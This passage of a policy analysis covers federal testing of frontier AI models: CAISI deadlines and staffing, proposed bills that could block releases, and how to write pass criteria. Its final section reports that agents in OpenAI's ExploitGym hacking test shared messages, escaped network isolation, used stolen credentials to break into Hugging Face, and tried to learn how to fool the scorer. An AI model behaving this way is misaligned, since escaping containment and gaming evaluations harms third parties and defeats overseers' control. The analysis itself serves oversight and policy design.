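Khan also warns that state laws could end before the federal test begins. OpenAI wants the federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks. Congress could cancel those laws immediately, but the federal test would start only once CAISI was ready. In between, developers might no longer have to follow California's SB 53 or pay for an Illinois audit, with nothing in their place. OpenAI proposes replacing state law only when the "comprehensive" framework is in place, but a framework can become law years before anyone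 can run the tests. Congress could close the gap by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI has completed a set number of evaluations.

Khan's most serious objection is that the duty "binds least when capacity is thinnest", because the developer may release the model once the deadline passes. An overworked agency would miss more deadlines, and more models would reach the public without a finished test. She accepts that disclosure and liability would remain, but neither would undo a catastrophe.

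### Why have a deadline at all

Without a deadline, an agency that has no veto can still stop a release by never finishing its tests. A twelve-week delay would cost the developer $600 million in sales on a model that would bring in $50 million a week. Officials may also prefer to keep testing, since the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for a late product. If the government wanted to punish a company for political reasons, a slow evaluation would be harder to challenge in court than an open refusal.

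Khan recognizes part of this argument. She considers it legitimate to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and a release, but she thinks losing the only firm stop harms safety. Whether a government should have the power to stop a release is separate from how long it may take to decide. Even an agency with a veto needs a time limit, and every time limit needs a default for what happens when it runs out.

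The choice of default matters most when there are more models than the agency can test. Suppose five developers each release six covered versions a year, which makes 30 evaluations. CAISI has three teams, and each evaluation takes one team six weeks. If the teams work all year without a break, they can complete

3 × 52 / 6 = 26

evaluations, four fewer than needed. Suppose also that the deadline is eight weeks after CAISI receives a model. A model can then wait up to two weeks for a free team and still get its result on time. The table compares three defaults, assuming that models arrive at even intervals and CAISI takes them in order.

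| When the deadline passes | Models released without a finished test | Longest wait for a free team |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may release | About 4 a year | 2 weeks |
| CAISI gets one extension of six weeks, and then the developer may release | None in the first year, about 4 a year afterward | 8 weeks |
| The developer must wait for the result | None | 8 weeks after one year, 16 after two, 24 after three |

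OpenAI proposes the first default, and Khan suggests a time-limited extension as one alternative. An extension adds time but no staff, so in this example it only postpones the problem by about a year. That year could still be useful if CAISI used it to hire a fourth team, since four teams could complete about 34 evaluations a year. Otherwise the queue fills up, developers wait longer than before, and about four models a year are still released without a finished test.

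Developers compete and may answer a rival's new model with one of their own, so real releases would come at uneven intervals. Suppose all five developers submit a model on the same day, six times a year. The three teams start on three of the models. The other two models would wait six weeks for a team, and their results would come after twelve weeks, well past the deadline. Under OpenAI's default, developers could release 12 of the year's 30 models without a finished test, three times as many as with even arrivals. The teams would also be idle for more than two weeks before each new round.

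An extension helps much more here. With six extra weeks, only 3 models in the first year would be released without a finished test, because the teams could use the quiet weeks to catch up. To finish every test within the original eight weeks, CAISI would need five teams, and they would be idle for nearly a third of the year, which a budget office might well call waste.

All three defaults are equally definite because an inspector only has to compare dates. They differ in who suffers when the agency is understaffed. If developers may release, the public does, and Congress could cut CAISI's budget without delaying a single product. If developers must wait, they suffer the delay themselves and have a strong reason to lobby for more staff. OpenAI deserves some credit because its blueprint asks for funding and faster hiring before the duty begins. But the law could outlast OpenAI's support for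 that funding, and a later Congress could keep the deadline and drop the money.

A single fixed extension is probably the best of the three for an agency that is nearly large enough. It gives the agency more time in busy periods and still limits how long officials can delay a release. If the agency is far too small, no default works well, and Khan's other suggestion, funding that keeps pace with the number of evaluations, would matter more than the wording of the deadline.

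CAISI could also choose which models to leave out. If it tested the most capable ones first, the four it missed each year might be minor updates. A law could require CAISI to finish late tests after release and send the developer the results. Late results help if the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model, but not if it has published the model's parameters, because it cannot recall the copies.

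The law would also have to specify when the countdown to the deadline starts. If it started when the developer submitted a form, the developer could provide a working model three weeks later, leaving CAISI five weeks for a six-week test. The countdown should start when CAISI has received everything on a published list, such as the version of the model without safeguards and the tools that users will have, and should pause while CAISI waits for an answer from the developer. Inspectors could check both from a log.

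### Whether the government should be the tester

OpenAI wants CAISI to test models before release and also to certify private assessors, who would examine developers periodically. Khan questions whether the private assessors are needed. The government usually relies on private assessors when it has too many assessments to do itself, as in FedRAMP, the federal program that checks cloud services. With only about five developers, it could do the work directly, and perhaps sooner than it could create a certified private industry. She accepts that a mix of government and private assessment may become reasonable as the number of model versions grows.

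To judge whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and much of that knowledge is classified. This gives government testers an advantage that private firms would struggle to match, but the knowledge is spread across agencies. The executive order makes other agencies, including the NSA, responsible for the classified cyber benchmark. CAISI's own task is to lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the center's new name. (President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in September, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.) Khan notes that sharing classified material would require clearances and arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form.

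Classified tests also conflict with the blueprint's clause on publication. A developer could not publish the details of a finding based on nuclear secrets, so outsiders would have to trust the government's summary without being able to check it.

The government is short of money and staff. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If it spent everything on the 30 evaluations in the example, each would get about $333,000. At AISI's average cost, 300 attempts at each of its 71 hacking tasks would use about $210,000 of that, before any staff were paid. Khan cites a draft House bill that implies about $100 million a year, which would provide far more for each evaluation. She considers computing cheap compared with expert staff at that level of funding.

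Most of the experts CAISI needs work for the companies it tests, or could. OpenAI suggests giving CAISI the hiring powers that Congress gave CHIPS for America, the federal semiconductor program, so that it could recruit faster and pay competitively. Khan replies that such powers speed up hiring without closing the pay gap with industry. The center has also had trouble keeping its leaders. One director lost the job within days in April 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The center still had only an acting director in November.

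A government tester avoids the conflict of interest in Illinois, where the developer chooses and pays its auditor, but it has other conflicts. Its staff, like private auditors, may move to and from the companies they test, so Khan recommends recusal rules and waiting periods, which the blueprint does not mention. CAISI would also develop some of its methods with the developers, which gives them influence over what counts as dangerous. Khan would let companies contribute but have CAISI publish the methods, get independent validation and keep the final say.

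Political pressure is a separate risk. NIST lists among the center's tasks representing US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. That is an awkward task for a body that may have to publicize the faults of American models. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A month later, ABC News carried an Associated Press story that cited two unnamed former officials as saying the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps money. The center had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members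 of Congress began asking why.

An agency can therefore be independent of the developers but not of the president. A law could reduce the risk by requiring CAISI to publish an unclassified summary of every mandatory test within a fixed number of days. The blueprint leaves publication to the developer, which is more likely to play down a bad result. If both had to publish, readers could compare the two versions.

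Private evaluators could also run the tests that CAISI cannot get to in time. In the example with even arrivals, that would be about four tests a year, which a few firms could handle. CAISI could assign the firm at random and pay it from a common fund, so that a developer would gain nothing by submitting a model when CAISI is busy. This default would leave fewer models untested than OpenAI's without letting the queue grow, but private firms could not do the classified part of a test, and many releases at once would overload them too.

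### What the test would cost a new developer

OpenAI promises in its blueprint not to burden startups and to avoid "locking today's industry structure into law". Khan replies that the promise depends on where the threshold lies and who pays, and OpenAI specifies neither. She compares the evaluation and audit duties to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it enters the frontier. If a private evaluation cost $1 million, six a year would take 30% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 million, but would hardly matter to one that earned $20 billion. A test that CAISI ran at public expense would remove most of that difference.

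Familiarity with the process also favors the established companies. The Next Web observed that large developers already do everything on OpenAI's September list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. The secrecy of the August framework makes this worse, because a company can't plan for the test without knowing the threshold. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the framework's thresholds or which partners would get early access. Congress could publish a threshold based on compute or spending and keep only the test questions classified.

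New developers would also add to the queue. A sixth company with six covered versions would raise the number of evaluations in the example from 30 to 36, and the shortfall from 4 to 10. Under OpenAI's default, developers could release ten models a year without a finished test. If they had to wait for a free team instead, the delay would reach about 20 weeks by the end of the first year. A startup with one product and little cash would find that delay much harder to survive than OpenAI would.

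## Proposals under which a failed test stops a release

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would test models but could not stop a release. Anthropic and several members of Congress have proposed giving the government that power, but none of their proposals is law. Anthropic's is in the Advanced AI Framework of June 2026. The four from Congress are a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal and three bills from 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act.

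A law that stops a release because of a test result needs a criterion for passing. Most of these proposals leave an official, an evaluator or a court to judge whether a model is too dangerous, and none appears to express the criterion as a score.

### Who tests and who can stop a model

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a testing program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials such as code and training data on request. A developer that released a model without doing so would owe at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't require any particular test result, so a model could do badly on every test and still be released. Only a developer's refusal to take part stops a release, and two inspectors could easily agree on whether it had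 refused.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe much as California does, but it also includes help with building a cyber weapon, so it covers some attacks directed by a human hacker.

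Private organizations licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce would assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If one concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary would not have to act on a referral and could act without one, so a failed test would be neither required for a block nor enough to cause one.

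Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision keeps the power to block dangerous models, sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in force. The July text would have overridden state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI.

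Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised placing independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. His bill goes further and would require approval before a developer can release an advanced model. Private verification organizations would evaluate the models, as in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill in effect formalizes the Trump administration's current approach, although the June executive order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

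The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three current bills. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep to them.

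| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers a block | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Department of Energy | The developer does not take part | The statute itself, enforced by fines |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | The developer and an independent evaluator | One of four violations | An agency, or a court if the agency has to sue |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | The developer, with licensed private assessors for the largest companies | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterward |
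| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Private verification organizations | The model has no approval | A regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, 2026) | Government evaluators inside the company | The model misses government standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | The Secretary of Commerce |

If officials act too slowly, the MONITOR Act would delay the release of products, while the FRONTIER Act would allow models to be released unless the Secretary intervened.

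Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency power would start almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes it as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". For well over a year, the Secretary would have to decide what counts as such a danger without the standards the rest of the act is meant to supply.

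The most important gap in the July FRONTIER bill may be its compute threshold. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Secretary could block only frontier models. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less. If one of those models proved dangerous, the Secretary could not use this power to stop it. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, although training is becoming more efficient and dangerous abilities may soon take less compute. Anthropic's own proposal has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

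### Anthropic's four grounds for a block

Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would read developers' system cards, their six-monthly risk reports and the reviews by independent evaluators. It could act on procedural grounds if any of these were missing, if the evaluator was not "sufficiently disinterested or qualified", or if the evaluator had too little time or access. It could also act if an assessment found that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in place.

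Missing documents can be judged almost by rule, since any two inspectors can check whether a risk report appeared within six months of the previous one. They might still disagree about whether the developer owed a system card at all, because the framework requires one only for a model that is "materially more capable" than the developer's earlier models or has materially weaker safeguards. A more worried inspector would count a smaller gain as material. Requiring a card for every covered model would remove the disagreement and add little work, since the large developers already publish one for most models.

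How inspectors would determine whether an evaluator is qualified depends on which of Anthropic's options the law adopts. Under a licensing system, they would look the evaluator up in a register. If the agency instead reviewed qualifications "qualitatively", an inspector who distrusted a reassuring evaluation might judge the evaluator unqualified for that reason.

Time and access are harder to fix in rules, because the framework measures them by what a "high-integrity evaluation" needs. A law could set the number of days and the model versions to hand over. It could also require the evaluator to sign a statement, before reporting any results, that it had enough time and access. Inspectors would only have to check for the signature. The statement would account for differences between models better than a fixed number of days, but an evaluator hoping for a contract the next year might sign too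 readily.

Anthropic has drafted the "significant risk" ground so that the agency only has to determine whether the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation "found" such a risk, not judge the risk itself. Two inspectors reading the same report could agree on that even if they disagreed about the model. The evaluator judges the risk instead, and evaluators with the same evidence may well reach different findings.

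This also gives everyone a reason to choose their words carefully. A developer that wrote "significant risk" in its own report would give grounds for banning its next product, so it will probably write something milder. The framework refers to the risk assessment "and/or" the independent evaluation, which suggests that one such finding is enough for a ban. If so, a company that hired three evaluators would be more likely to have its release blocked than a company that hired only the one the framework requires.

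Many evaluations will be inconclusive. Suppose an evaluator reports that it saw no dangerous ability but could not rule one out in the time available. That is not a finding of significant risk, so the release goes ahead. If the law instead required a finding that the risk was *not* significant, the same report would stop the release. Drafters can specify in advance what happens when evaluators are uncertain, so that two inspectors would agree on the result.

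Even a clear finding might come too late. The framework requires a system card at release, and the evaluator reviews the most recent risk report. A model released just after one report might not appear in the next for almost six months. The main remedy short of a fine is a ban on releasing *further* covered models until the developer corrects the violation. The agency could restrict a model already in use only "in extreme cases". On a literal reading, a failed test would usually stop the next release. To stop the tested model's release, the law would have to require the evaluation to be finished first, or let the agency go to court before the release date.

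In October, Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaked. A spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers would still have to test their models and submit them to independent evaluation, as New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reported. But the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. This is the ground for a block that requires the most judgment, and the government could no longer use the ones inspectors could check most easily, such as a missing report or an unqualified evaluator.

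### Three ways to write a pass criterion

The simplest pass criterion is a score ceiling, such as a ban on releasing any model that scores above 50 percent on a named hacking test. Two inspectors would agree on the result if the law also fixed the test conditions, including the number of runs. On a test of 40 independent tasks, a model with a 55 percent chance of solving each one would score 50 percent or less in about a third of runs. A developer that could run the test three times and file the lowest score would have about a two-in-three chance of passing.

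A criterion can also describe a capability in words. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023, has tied stronger safeguards to a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. Developers can replace the tests with better ones without changing the description. But inspectors would have to agree on how much help is significant and which test results show it.

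The criterion can instead be a judgment of the risk that remains after safeguards, as in Anthropic's fourth ground and the assessments in the July FRONTIER bill. The bill's private assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This kind of criterion comes closest to what the public cares about. It can allow the release of a highly capable model with good safeguards and stop a less capable one without them.

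It is also the hardest to apply, because the result can depend on whether the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent or 3 percent, and no existing test can distinguish the two. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits, and the feared catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the assessor simply multiplies that cost by its probability, the model passes at a 1 percent risk, where the expected loss is $10 billion, but fails at 3 percent, where it is $30 billion.

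The same arithmetic allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. A model with $200 billion in expected benefits would pass even with a 15 percent chance of causing that trillion-dollar catastrophe. Few people would accept this. An assessor could give catastrophes extra weight, but the bill does not specify how much.

The Secretary's own test is no more definite. The FRONTIER bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. On a literal reading, a model that might contribute to a disaster in five years poses an imminent catastrophic risk today. A court would probably read "imminent" more narrowly, but the bill could have settled the point by specifying a time limit, for example by requiring that the harm could plausibly occur within 90 days.

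### How quickly the scores move

Scores on dangerous-capability tests have risen faster than most legislatures can act. Cybench is a set of hacking exercises taken from competitions. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9 percent of the tasks with ten attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, solved 76.5 percent. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them with thirty attempts at each.

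A 50 percent ceiling on Cybench scores, set by law in early 2025, would have started blocking new flagship models about seven months later, less time than the EU took to write its code of practice. Within a year, the legislature would have had to raise the ceiling or let it block models that nobody considered exceptional. Raising it would have helped only briefly, because once several models solve nearly every task, as happened with both Cybench and AISI's hacking suite, regulators can no longer use the test to tell a dangerous model from an ordinary one.

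A ceiling could be set relative to the market, for example by allowing each model to score up to 10 points more than the best one already on sale. This ceiling would never go out of date, but it would not stop many releases. Starting from 33 percent, six releases in a row could legally raise the best score to 93 percent.

Developers have had similar trouble with their own thresholds. In October 2024 Anthropic turned a threshold for autonomous abilities into a "checkpoint", so that a model reaching it would trigger further tests and faster preparation of safeguards instead of the stronger safeguards previously required. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In the third version of its policy, in February 2026, it dropped the promise to hold back training whenever adequate safeguards were not ready.

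Some of these changes were probably honest corrections of thresholds written before anyone had much experience with them. But each change also benefited the company, and an outsider cannot easily tell which motive was behind it. This is a good reason to let someone other than the developer revise a pass criterion. Congress could not have revised the thresholds as often as Anthropic did, which is a reason to keep the numbers out of the statute.

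### A 50 percent ceiling and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent on a hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). To limit misuse, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the new model's training, which cut its score from 90.5 percent to 81 percent.

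A 50 percent ceiling would have allowed the predecessor and blocked both versions of the new model. Moonshot's precaution undid 9.5 of the 57.5 points the model had gained, or about a sixth. Getting below the ceiling would have required undoing about 70 percent of the gain, and it is unclear whether removing training material can do that without ruining the model's ability to write ordinary software.

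The ceiling would have flagged the jump from 33 percent to more than 80 percent in one generation, which deserves attention, without anyone having to exercise judgment. Above 50 percent, however, it is a poor guide to danger because it treats 51 percent and 90.5 percent alike. A developer that could not get below 50 percent would gain nothing by going from 90.5 percent to 81. The precaution was probably worth taking, but Moonshot would have had no legal reason to take it under the ceiling.

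The score also applies only to the model as Moonshot trained it. Moonshot published the model's parameters in November, as Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so anyone with enough computing power can train it further on the material that Moonshot left out. Davidson and colleagues found that such training is usually cheap. An attacker's version might therefore score 90 percent again, or higher. Likewise, a model that scored 49 percent could pass and then exceed the ceiling within weeks of its release. The ceiling is least reliable for models with published parameters, which no government can recall. A law could address this by requiring developers to retrain such a model for hacking before they test it.

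Whether 81 percent is dangerous also depends on facts outside the test. If the tasks take an expert an hour, a high score is only weak evidence that the model could carry out a network attack that would take an expert 20 hours. If attackers can already use other models that score 80 percent, releasing one more adds little danger. The same skill also helps defenders. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. A 50 percent ceiling on hacking skill would very likely have kept that model from the people who fix such flaws.

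The score would be more useful as a trigger for closer examination than as a reason to stop the release. If a model scored above 50 percent, the law could require a full outside evaluation before release, including attempts at retraining and at long attacks. Both versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have needed one. If lawmakers set the number too low, the result would be an unnecessary evaluation, which is a much smaller burden than an unnecessary ban. However, a US law could not have prevented Moonshot from publishing the parameters in China. It could only have stopped companies under US jurisdiction from offering the model.

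### Political misuse of the power to block

An administration that can stop a company's main product can use that power to get other things from the company. In 2026, for example, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in a dispute that began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), one federal court found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation. Judges can therefore disagree about whether such a decision is political, even when they have the record.

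Anthropic's framework offers several checks on the agency's power. The agency might have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing it. It could act only on the four listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer could challenge a remedy in expedited court review.

Limiting the agency to listed violations is a strong protection against invented dangers, because an official who dislikes a company could not act against it without an evaluator's finding or a gap in the paperwork. But an official may have good information that no evaluator has, such as intelligence that a terrorist group is using a model to design a pathogen. The agency could then do nothing until an evaluator reached the same conclusion.

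Definite grounds also give less protection against favoritism than they seem to. If a critic of the administration and one of its friends both file their risk reports a day late, the agency could sue the critic for a real violation and overlook the friend's. The requirement of equal treatment forbids this, but the critic would need to know about the friend's late report to prove unequal treatment. The law could require the agency to publish every violation it finds, with its reasons for acting or not acting, and compliance with that duty would be easy to check.

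The July FRONTIER bill takes almost the opposite approach. The Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule that official. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without a technical assessment, and in urgent cases without warning the developer. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide it. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on new findings.

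The developer cannot challenge the evidence in court until the final order, although it can argue that the law itself is unconstitutional. A model that brings in $50 million a week would lose about $320 million in sales over 45 days. Once the order is final, the court could overturn it only if it was unlawful or "arbitrary" and "capricious", a test under which judges usually defer to an agency's technical judgment. The fine for defying an order is up to $10 million a day, which is more than that model earns, and willful violators could go to prison.

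The bill does set some strict limits. The Secretary must state the conditions for ending the order and lift it once they are met. Congress must receive a copy within three days. The bill also bars any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This ban covers only that ground, so an administration that wanted to punish a company could give a different reason, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

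Under Anthropic's leaked draft, a federal court would decide whether to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition the court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to either of them, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

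Requiring the government to go to court first protects the developer, but the model may be in use while the judges deliberate. If the Secretary can act first, the public is better protected, though a harmless model may be off the market for weeks. A wrongful order is easier to repair than a harmful release, because a court can end the order and the developer can resume sales, but nobody can recall published parameters or undo an attack. A short provisional order that ends automatically unless a court confirms it therefore seems the best compromise. Anthropic's framework allows for this in cases of imminent risk, and the FRONTIER bill would be close to it if a court, rather than the Secretary, held the hearing within those 45 days.

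Rules can easily specify how long the order lasts and who must confirm it. Whether the risk justified the order remains a matter of judgment. The draft would require judges to decide this "without deference", although they have the least technical training of anyone in the process.

### Large companies, useful models and who revises the criterion

A power to block can also protect companies already at the frontier. If approval takes three months, a company with ten products on the market can wait more easily than one that needs its first product to pay its staff. A score ceiling that applied only to new models would protect established companies more, because they could keep selling a model that scored 80 percent while a newcomer could not release one that scored 55 percent.

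The proposals deal with this mostly through size thresholds. The July FRONTIER bill requires only companies with billions in revenue to undergo assessments by licensed organizations, and Anthropic's framework exempts companies below both its revenue and spending thresholds. These thresholds exempt most startups from routine testing, but they also exempt a small company with a very capable model. The Secretary's emergency power in the FRONTIER bill, however, covers any developer above the compute threshold. The framework's requirement to hold equally capable models to the same standard would prevent the unfair ceiling, provided the agency applied it to models already on sale.

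Delaying a release affects users as well as developers. A model that can design a dangerous virus may also speed up vaccine research, and nobody sees the benefits lost during each month of a block. The July FRONTIER bill would reduce this loss by letting the Secretary restrict a model only for certain users or purposes, or only until it has a particular safeguard. Vetted security companies could then use a strong hacking model while the public waited. The SAFE AI Act could add to the delay because it also requires tests before internal use. Developers use their own models for research, so a slow test could hold up that research, including work on safeguards.

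Many advocates think a law that is too weak is the larger danger. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote that the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were then working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws.

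Others doubt that the government could write such standards well. Lori Trahan's office collected responses to the July FRONTIER bill in *What They're Saying*, where Andrew Freedman of the organization Fathom argues that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He prefers competing private verifiers who are held accountable for results. The bill reflects this view. Each verifier applying for a license would propose its own benchmarks and methods and a plan for keeping them current. It could lose the license if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified proved inadequately protected and it had not warned of the problem.

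Losing a license is a real penalty, but it may come only after someone has been hurt. The bill also makes licensed organizations immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which weakens the claim that they are accountable for results. Two organizations could hold licenses for methods of very different strictness. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, but unless those are firm, developers would prefer the organization with the laxer method.

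Anthropic's draft provides no way to set such a minimum. As Hashim explains, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and evaluators could certify themselves. Because the draft would override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could make the criterion stricter. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has said the company will revise the language on state laws, and suggested that future proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

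## The July 2026 break-in during a test and the question of when to test

Most of the laws and proposals so far require developers to test a model before they release it to the public. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's computers. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack.

### What happened

The target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so that the scores would reflect the models' real ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

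The tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Some agents reached the internet through a flaw in the server, collected login credentials that other people had left exposed, and used them to enter Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. About 700 agents took part. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

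According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI did not link the attack to its test until July 20, a week after the break-in and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

There had been earlier signs. In May, agents in training runs were swapping messages through the shared server, and by May 26, more than six weeks before the attack, some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On June 27 a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after agents had taken control of the server and it had stopped working, OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached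 the internet again the next day.

OpenAI is the only source for most of these warnings. The three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at the company. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behavior around the attack, and they did not examine the earlier training runs or judge whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

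California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta's complaint accuses the company of deliberately running experiments without the safeguards it builds into its public models. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

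The allegation about missing safeguards is only partly fair as a criticism of the test, because a hacking test with the filters on would understate what the model can do. But without filters, a developer depends entirely on the barriers around the test, and OpenAI had evidence that agents could get past them.

### Containing the test

A duty to test before public release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, and it would never have applied to the main model. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, called that model "pre-release". A month later, the technical report described it as a research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release. Under a law tied to release, the duty to test the model would depend on whether the developer intended to release it, which an inspector cannot verify.

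An earlier test would not necessarily have prevented the attack either, since the agents carried it out during a test. The more often developers run hacking tests without safeguards, the more chances agents have to escape the test environment. A law that requires such tests should also cover how developers contain the agents.

Much of this could be written as a rule. The law could require two independent barriers between the agents and the internet, an attempt by outside specialists to break through them before the first test, and a shutdown within a fixed time after a serious alert. OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk tests, and it expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Such a policy would probably have stopped the run that caused the alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in,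 though agents in later runs might still have escaped.

Inspectors could check that the barriers existed and how long a shutdown took, but a checklist would not show whether the barriers could contain a model that finds previously unknown flaws, as these agents did.

California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to have a written safety protocol, and the ability to shut a model down fully and promptly, before they began to train it. An inspector can check that the shutdown works before there is a model to test. In August 2026 OpenAI was still developing tools to stop evaluations across the company.

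### Five moments a rule could name

| Test is due | How an inspector could date it | What a test at that point would miss |
|---|---|---|
| At a compute milestone in training | Training logs | Abilities and behavior that come from later training |
| Before internal use | Access records, once the law defines "use" | Harm during training, and tools added later |
| Before release to selected customers | The first customer account outside the company | Harm from internal use, and changes made before general release |
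| Before general release | The public launch | Models that the developer keeps for itself |
| Before publication of the weights | The date of the upload | Models whose weights stay private, which includes most American frontier models |

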